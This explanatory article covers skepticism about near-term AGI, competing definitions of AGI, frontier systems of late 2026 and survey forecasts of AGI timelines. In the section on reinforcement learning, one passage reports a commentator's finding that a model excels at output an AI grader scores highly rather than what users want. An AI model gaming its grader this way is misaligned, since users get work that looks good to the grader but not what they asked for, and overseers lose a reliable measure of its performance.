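# Skepticism about near-term AGI, and whether transformative AI must be general

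## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and even more about when such a system will exist. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, claimed that its newest model probably marked the arrival of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Skeptics of near-term AGI doubt that scaling up and refining current methods will soon produce it. A related question is whether AI could remake the economy or the sciences while staying narrow, that is, capable in only one domain or a few related ones. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other, since someone who thinks AGI is far off may still expect enormous change from narrow systems. Even someone who expects AGI next year may think the economy will need decades to absorb it.

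### How a frontier system is made

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion of them, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Training is the process of finding good values for these parameters.

Most of that work happens in pretraining. The developer splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p approaches zero. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this over trillions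 of tokens. The text comes from the public internet, from partners, and from material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser sets out an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Agüera y Arcas argues that guessing the next word is a special skill, though it sounds narrow, because good guesses require a great deal of knowledge about the world. To continue "the capital of Mongolia is", a network needs some geography, and to continue a half-finished proof, it needs some mathematics.

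"Scaling" means increasing the inputs to training (parameters, data and the computation needed to process them) while leaving the method mostly alone. Developers bet on it because the loss falls in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The fit put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Exponents that small mean steeply diminishing returns. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited model size takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the part that comes from limited data takes about twelve times as many tokens. Optimists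 emphasize how regular the curve is, while skeptics emphasize how much more scale each improvement requires. The formula also predicts only the loss on text, not which abilities will appear at a given loss or whether a model at that level could hold down a job.

Pretraining yields a model that continues text plausibly. Reinforcement learning (RL) then makes it better at completing tasks. The developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Scores can come from human raters, another AI model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks are quick, which favors programming and mathematics over work that is slow to check and is probably one reason models' skills are so uneven. Training toward a score can also go wrong. The AI commentator thezvi,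 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found OpenAI's latest model very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

A trained model can also vary how much computation it spends on each question. Before it answers, it writes out intermediate reasoning, sometimes at great length, trying approaches and dropping those that fail. Its parameters do not change during this process. Developers offer the amount of reasoning as a setting. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has four levels of thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and GPT-6.2 Astra has five. Rankings depend on the setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis at its maximum effort, but thezvi notes that it ties with its rivals at a more ordinary setting.

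The last component is the harness, the software around a model that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. The model outputs a request, such as to run a command or click a button. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and this loop repeats until the job ends. One model can also direct others, as Neon does with copies of a smaller Google model working in parallel.

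Developers improve the harness as well as the model, and their published figures can mix the two. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model and harness together completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone arguing about what "the AI" can do therefore has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its harness.

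### What leading systems do in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. These models write software, search the web, work through long documents, and operate a computer much as an office worker would. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, according to Anthropic figures listed by TecAdmin. The models' reliability lags behind their abilities. On a benchmark that asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered only 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof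 while working with an internal version of Claude and released it on November 20. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. By Alpöge's account, in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In the same month thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what its user had asked for.

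### Breadth, level and effect

A system's breadth is the range of things it can do, its level is how well it does them compared with human experts, and its effect is what happens to society as a result. Anyone who concludes from a result like the Riemann proof that AGI has arrived, or nearly arrived, confuses these three properties.

AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, performs at a high level but lacks breadth. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and in a blind assessment in 2020 many of its predictions came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. No human expert can do this by studying the sequence. But AlphaFold cannot write a sentence or do arithmetic. Musser describes the early large language models, by contrast, as general although barely articulate. They could attempt translation, summary, arithmetic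 and verse, but did most of it badly.

A technology can have a transformative effect without broad or strong cognitive abilities. The steam engine had no cognitive ability, and it helped bring about the industrial revolution. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change on that scale, whatever its design or breadth. No AI system has done so yet, but a cheap, mediocre, narrow system would qualify if enough of the economy came to run on it.

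Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability that solved the Riemann Hypothesis may not carry far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the proof is evidence of extraordinary ability but only weak evidence of breadth. It is still some evidence of breadth because, unlike AlphaFold, which DeepMind built for proteins, these models grew out of general training on text and were not built as theorem provers.

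AI's economic effects may also come later than the capabilities that cause them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organization RAND that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked. It distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues give the historical example of the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. They add that software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the length of that lag is a poor guide to AI.

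The three properties are distinct concepts, but engineers may not be able to separate them in practice. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains an open-ended range of other abilities. If he is right, a developer who wants a strong scientific assistant that can read the literature may end up with a general system even if no one wanted one.

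### Where the terms came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Few people noticed the term then. It caught on after Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s as the title for a collection of essays. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, appeared in 2007.

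Goertzel and Legg wanted a term for research into broadly capable machines, as opposed to the specialized programs that dominated the field at the time. Goertzel recalls in Musser that colleagues considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines a crank. He saw the human level as "an arbitrary point" on the way to something higher. The term originally referred to breadth of ability, but it has since come to imply a level of ability and, to some extent, its effects. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people who use it now mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness, and OpenAI's charter ties it to outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

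Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Sarma and colleagues, later forecasters often turned this into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. In 2021 Karnofsky described one route to such a change, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". A system of that kind would have to do research, but the definition leaves open whether it would also have to be general.

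### Four kinds of skepticism

People who get the label "AGI skeptic" hold at least four different views, and evidence against one of them can leave the others untouched.

Some think AGI is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer could run. Poor test scores cannot establish this, because today's failures are weak evidence about what machines could do in principle, but one working AGI would refute it. The main question is whether a machine has to model the brain to match its abilities. An engineer can accept everything Landgrebe and Smith claim about modeling brains and still think it does not.

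A second group accepts that AGI is possible but holds that current methods cannot reach it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that neither scaling up language models nor reinforcement learning would be enough, and that machines need an internal model of how the world behaves to plan with. The relevant evidence is whether systems' failings persist as training grows. But current methods keep changing. Frontier systems now combine pretraining with large-scale reinforcement learning, long reasoning at answer time and elaborate harnesses. Unless skeptics say in advance which additions would count as a new method, either side can claim that each one supports its view.

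A skeptic can also think that methods like today's will lead to AGI, but not soon. Ege Erdil took this position in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, where he argued that automating all remote work is more likely to take decades than a few years. Such an argument depends on how quickly computing power grows, models take on longer tasks, and revenue from real work rises. The Riemann proof counts somewhat against it because it came earlier than many people expected, but a single achievement in mathematics is weak evidence about the pace of progress in ordinary office work.

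Finally, some people think the concept of AGI is too vague for anyone to predict a date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no identifiable event will mark its arrival and that reaching it, under any of the usual definitions, would not by itself cause sudden economic change. The reception of GPT-6 Astra supports the first claim. OpenAI suggested that AGI had probably begun with that model in September 2026, but Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already announced its arrival in 2023. Goertzel, after using Astra, told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the early AGI community, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. Neither remark amounts to skepticism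 about near-term AGI, since a person can deny that AGI is here and still expect it next year. Vagueness cannot explain the whole dispute, however. Sarma and colleagues find that large disagreements remain even after people settle on one definition, including among people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data.

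## Definitions of AGI, and how one model fares under each

At the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he emphasized how well Astra operates a computer. OpenAI's launch page also listed near-perfect scores on tests of mathematics, hacking and unfamiliar puzzles. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Business Today (2026) reported that Brockman shared the post and welcomed the AGI era, but left open whether it began with Astra, the model before it or the one after.

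Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained that Huang's claim fits three different models equally well and so doesn't rest on a measurement of any of them. Marcus had been fairly warm on launch day. In a "hot take" of September 3, which gleem reposted on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said that Astra looked impressive and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because Astra builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. But on September 6 he replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

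There are plenty of definitions to choose from, and Astra's standing depends heavily on which one a person picks.

### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. Measuring this would require listing the work that people are paid for, weighting each kind by its value, and finding the share at which the system beats people while working largely on its own. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a version that an experimenter could in principle run, called the "Economic Turing Test". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the test, which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money, though he calls a system that reaches it transformative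 AI.

Small changes in wording can greatly change what counts as AGI. Google defines it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most *cognitive* tasks, which leaves out physical labor and any mention of pay. Microsoft describes the common view as AI that matches human performance at *all* tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that none of these companies specifies whether it means the best person at each task, a random person, or some average.

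The economic definition is weak because it depends on the labor market as much as on the machine. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what societies choose to reward. AI can also change which work is economically valuable. If it makes translation almost free, translation stops being a large part of economically valuable work, so a system's skill at translation counts for less under the definition.

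Astra doesn't meet this definition on the public evidence. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers software engineering and system administration, according to OpenAI figures in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also ranked it lower than its predecessor on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. These results compare Astra with other models or with a perfect score, not with workers, so they can't alone establish whether it meets the definition. Physical work makes the definition even harder to meet. If a third of the value of all work were physical, a system without a body would have to outperform workers on three quarters of the remaining value to reach half of the total.

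### Matching a human cognitive profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests the machine as a psychologist would test a person. The definition leaves out economic value because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

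Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence. Psychologists built it over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The result is a hierarchy with narrow skills, such as induction, at the bottom and broad abilities, such as reasoning, above them. The paper turns the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, defines AGI as a total of 100%, and divides each domain's points among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule.

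| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

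The zeros for memory storage come from mundane tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. Developers work around the problem by putting everything relevant into a very long input or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle appearance of generality and break down when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

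The total is the weakest part of this scheme. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, yet under equal weighting this failure lowers its score by only 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 90% with no memory would be misleading, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root), GPT-5 would drop from 57% to zero because its memory storage score is zero. The choice of mean depends on whether the abilities can substitute for one another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, which is a better argument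 for the geometric mean than for the arithmetic mean they used.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose ten faculties of their own, including metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of people the AI beats on each faculty, without combining the results into a total. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet complete such a profile for Astra.

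Astra probably falls short of 100% on the Hendrycks scale, though by how much is unclear. Four of the scale's points are for retrieving knowledge without making things up. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while OpenAI measured 4.2% in its internal tests. The tests must be quite different to produce such different rates, but a well-educated adult with a 51% rate on any test would not get full marks for retrieval.

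### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, thinks that lists of abilities measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that a developer can buy almost any fixed skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Intelligence, on his account, is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. In outline, and leaving out his technical weights, the measure averages this ratio over a chosen range of tasks:

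(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten thousand.

The range of tasks matters because no system is efficient at everything. Chollet points out that even people are specialized. They are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, which resembles ordinary navigation, but very bad at finding the *longest* one. They can solve spatial puzzles in two dimensions, do worse in three, and are practically unable to solve them in four. He concludes that generality is a spectrum and that "artificial general intelligence" in an absolute sense makes no sense as a goal. Researchers can still ask whether a machine learns as efficiently as people do across the range of things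 people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI on that basis, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Astra looks best under this definition. With OpenAI's own context-management features in the harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's interactive puzzle games. But it is hard to measure how much knowledge and experience Astra drew on to do this. Counting actions captures only experience within the game and leaves out what Astra learned from training on an enormous body of text. Chollet anticipated this problem in his 2019 paper. He writes that a fair test should assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as that objects persist and that other agents have goals, and that testers should not use it on systems that start with more. By that rule, Astra's result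 isn't a clean comparison with people, even though the games were new to it.

ARC Prize called Astra's performance a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. "Any skill a human can" covers far more than one benchmark can sample, so most of this definition remains untested for Astra, though the results so far are encouraging.

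### Reward over all computable environments

Chollet was arguing partly against Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wanted a definition with no reference to humans at all. Their informal version, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

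Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

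Legg and Hutter include the factor 2^(−K(μ)) because E is infinite, and giving infinitely many environments equal weight would not produce a finite average. The factor halves an environment's weight with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 100 bits has a weight below one in 10^30. This weighting builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. An intelligent person shown the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

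The formula ranks some systems sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores almost zero because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and it is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

This definition is the most precise one here, but it is the least useful for settling the argument of September 2026. Nobody can compute Υ for a real system, because no program can calculate K in general. *Universal Intelligence* notes that K can only be approximated, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score also depends on which reference computer one picks, and that simple environments dominate it.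 Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet they contribute almost nothing to the score. No value of Υ marks the human level, so even a perfect calculation for Astra wouldn't reveal whether it was AGI.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Legg returned to human benchmarks in 2023, when he and other DeepMind researchers, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, published "Levels of AGI". The paper replaces the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarize the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a Virtuoso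 system but a narrow one. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI".

The grid makes it possible to credit Astra's abilities without declaring that AGI has been achieved. It also treats autonomy separately, so a system doesn't need to act independently to qualify. But it doesn't define "most tasks". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to treating generality as binary, and in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) they propose five grades based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a concern about who controls the framework, because DeepMind wrote it and the choice of benchmarks and any later revisions remain tied to the company.

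Astra is at least an Emerging AGI on this scheme, but its predecessors were too, so Brockman can't have meant that. Whether it is a Competent AGI remains open until someone compares it with skilled adults on an agreed and very broad set of tasks.

### Minimal AGI and the ten tasks

Legg has since proposed a simpler bar, "minimal AGI", an agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human minds have achieved, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists. He suggests testing for minimal AGI by first giving the system a broad set of ordinary tasks. If it passes, a team of people then spends months looking for any ordinary cognitive task that it fails. If they find none, the system qualifies for all practical purposes.

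This procedure is appealing because critics choose the tasks, so a developer can't train for a fixed list. But its result depends on how hard the critics look. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That is a prediction, and Astra's status under minimal AGI is undecided until someone does the search. The GPT-5 scores suggest that memory would be a good place to start.

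Marcus set a much higher bar. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film well enough to explain its plot and its characters' motives
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
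- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write books of Pulitzer quality
- write screenplays of Oscar quality
- make a Nobel-level scientific discovery
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check

In September 2026 Marcus judged that Astra managed one or two of his ten points, according to Business Today. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and advisory firm Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, since he had already helped write the Hendrycks definition and several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. The accusation is half right. Marcus made the bet well before Astra existed, so he did not invent the tasks to exclude it. But three of them require prize-winning work, and a system that fails those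 can reach only seven. Ordinary competence alone cannot win the bet for AI, and nearly every human would fail it. Astra can therefore miss this target by a wide margin and still be AGI in the sense of matching a well-educated adult.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Most people would fail some of these tests, and that is central to the argument Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made in *Nature* in early 2026, months before Astra, that human-level general intelligence already exists. They reject requirements that no person meets, such as being perfect or being able to do everything that humans collectively can. They also don't require a humanlike makeup, since an alien could be intelligent without one. They require only breadth across many domains and enough depth in each. We attribute that to other people because of what they say and do, and Chen and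 his coauthors see no good reason to apply a stricter standard to machines. They conclude that language models meet the ordinary standard, because the models converse well enough to pass for human in Turing tests and solve expert problems in many fields.

They also reply to a list of objections. They argue that it doesn't matter that models need far more data than a child, because an ability counts however slowly it was acquired. They answer the complaint that models make things up by saying that people misremember too.

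Benjamin Todd disagrees in *Do we already have AGI?*, also written before Astra. He grants that current systems are impressively general and superhuman at some cognitive tasks. They are still worse than almost all humans at others, however, which rules them out under the most prominent definitions. Chen and his coauthors can respond that every individual has gaps, but human gaps are mostly things a person hasn't learned yet. An accountant who can't play chess can learn, and will remember next week what she learned today. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can only consult notes, and some jobs consist largely of building up knowledge that nobody has written down.

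Chollet would also reject the reply about data, since he defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and holds that massive training can produce skill without intelligence. The two sides disagree about what "intelligence" means, so no result from Astra could settle the dispute. They do make different predictions, however. If skill is what matters, a system that already performs well across many fields should cope with most new kinds of work, whereas if Chollet is right, it will struggle with work for which it has had little relevant training.

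The case in *Nature* is a good answer to anyone who says AGI requires perfection or a humanlike mind. It also shows that "general" was a fair description of language models well before September 2026. It is weaker evidence that their breadth is roughly human, because it puts less weight on the few things that nearly all people can do and models can't than on the many things models can do. Forrester's verdict on Astra, that AGI has arrived but is barely competent, falls between the two positions, and the "Levels of AGI" grid allows for it.

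### Whether to drop the term

Some critics think defining AGI is wasted effort or worse. Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025) argues that the term's vagueness is useful to the people who sell the technology, and that definitions vary to suit the financial interests of the companies trying to build it. It cites the $100 billion profit threshold in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI help executives attract private and public money, avoid accountability, and present homelessness or climate change as problems that software will solve. Their evidence about how people use the term shows that "AGI" works well as marketing, but the term could still refer to something real.

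Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AGI is not a milestone" that nobody can act on the concept. Businesses can't work out how to plan from an announcement that AGI has arrived, and governments can't work out which safeguards they need. The debate after the Astra launch supports their view, because people could argue about Huang's post without learning anything about what Astra would do in an office.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) collect definitions of AGI that describe different things, from Marcus's "flexible and general" intelligence to performing every cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. They argue that a shared label creates an illusion of consensus and makes it easier to pass off choices about values as technical ones. They want researchers to name specific goals and let more people help choose them. Even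 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several terms more specific than "AGI", including "pandemic AI", which can engineer a dangerous new pathogen, "recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without people, and "replacement AI", which makes human labor obsolete. Any of these would be more useful to a regulator than "AGI". But none of them indicates whether one system has roughly the breadth of a human mind. That breadth also matters, because a company that wants to replace a worker needs either a machine for each of the worker's tasks or a single machine that can learn all of them, and those are very different engineering projects. Researchers who drop the term "AGI" will still need a word for the single machine that can learn all the tasks.

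Dropping the term "AGI" would also release OpenAI from a promise. Its charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. One example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The commitment is already loose, and it would have no content if "AGI" meant nothing.

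## Forecast dates, and how earlier forecasts turned out

In December 2024, the research organization AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers about when machines would be able to do all human work. The median answer was 2042 among researchers who got one version of the question and 2098 among those who got the other, so quoting only one date can shift the forecast by more than half a century. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports both dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

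### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has run this survey four times since 2016, each time with researchers who publish in leading journals and conferences. It asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labor, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

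Survey respondents put full automation of occupations 56 years after HLMI in the latest survey and 69 years after it in the one before. In the first survey, in 2016, the median forecasts were 45 years away for HLMI and 120 years away for all jobs. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as logically equivalent.

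Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but the question is only about whether someone *could* build the machines. Some respondents may still have taken it to include deployment. The lead-up to the questions also differs. People who get the occupation version first give dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. After picturing the hardest case, they may well give a later date than people who have only considered "tasks" in the abstract. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers are unsure why the gap is so large.

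Even with a single definition of HLMI, the headline year depends on how analysts combine the answers and how the survey asks the question. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how three answers from each person become one year. A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analyst fits a smooth curve through those points, combines everyone's curves, and finds the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Fitting and combining the curves both require judgment. AI Impacts also asks some people for the year that matches a given probability and others for the probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues find that framing effects like this can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

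The trend is more informative than any of the dates, because AI Impacts has repeated its main questions with nearly the same wording. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The median for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Individual researchers still disagree widely, as AI Impacts noted when it released the 2023 results.

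The sample may lean toward later dates. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the latest survey, and about 10% replied. Its researchers think people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. This could matter a lot, because academics and lab researchers seem to differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. Lab researchers see unreleased systems, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on AI doing well, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better information.

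### Panels, platforms and polls

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's round from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote on the same page gives a different definition, with "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks, which may be why secondary accounts disagree.

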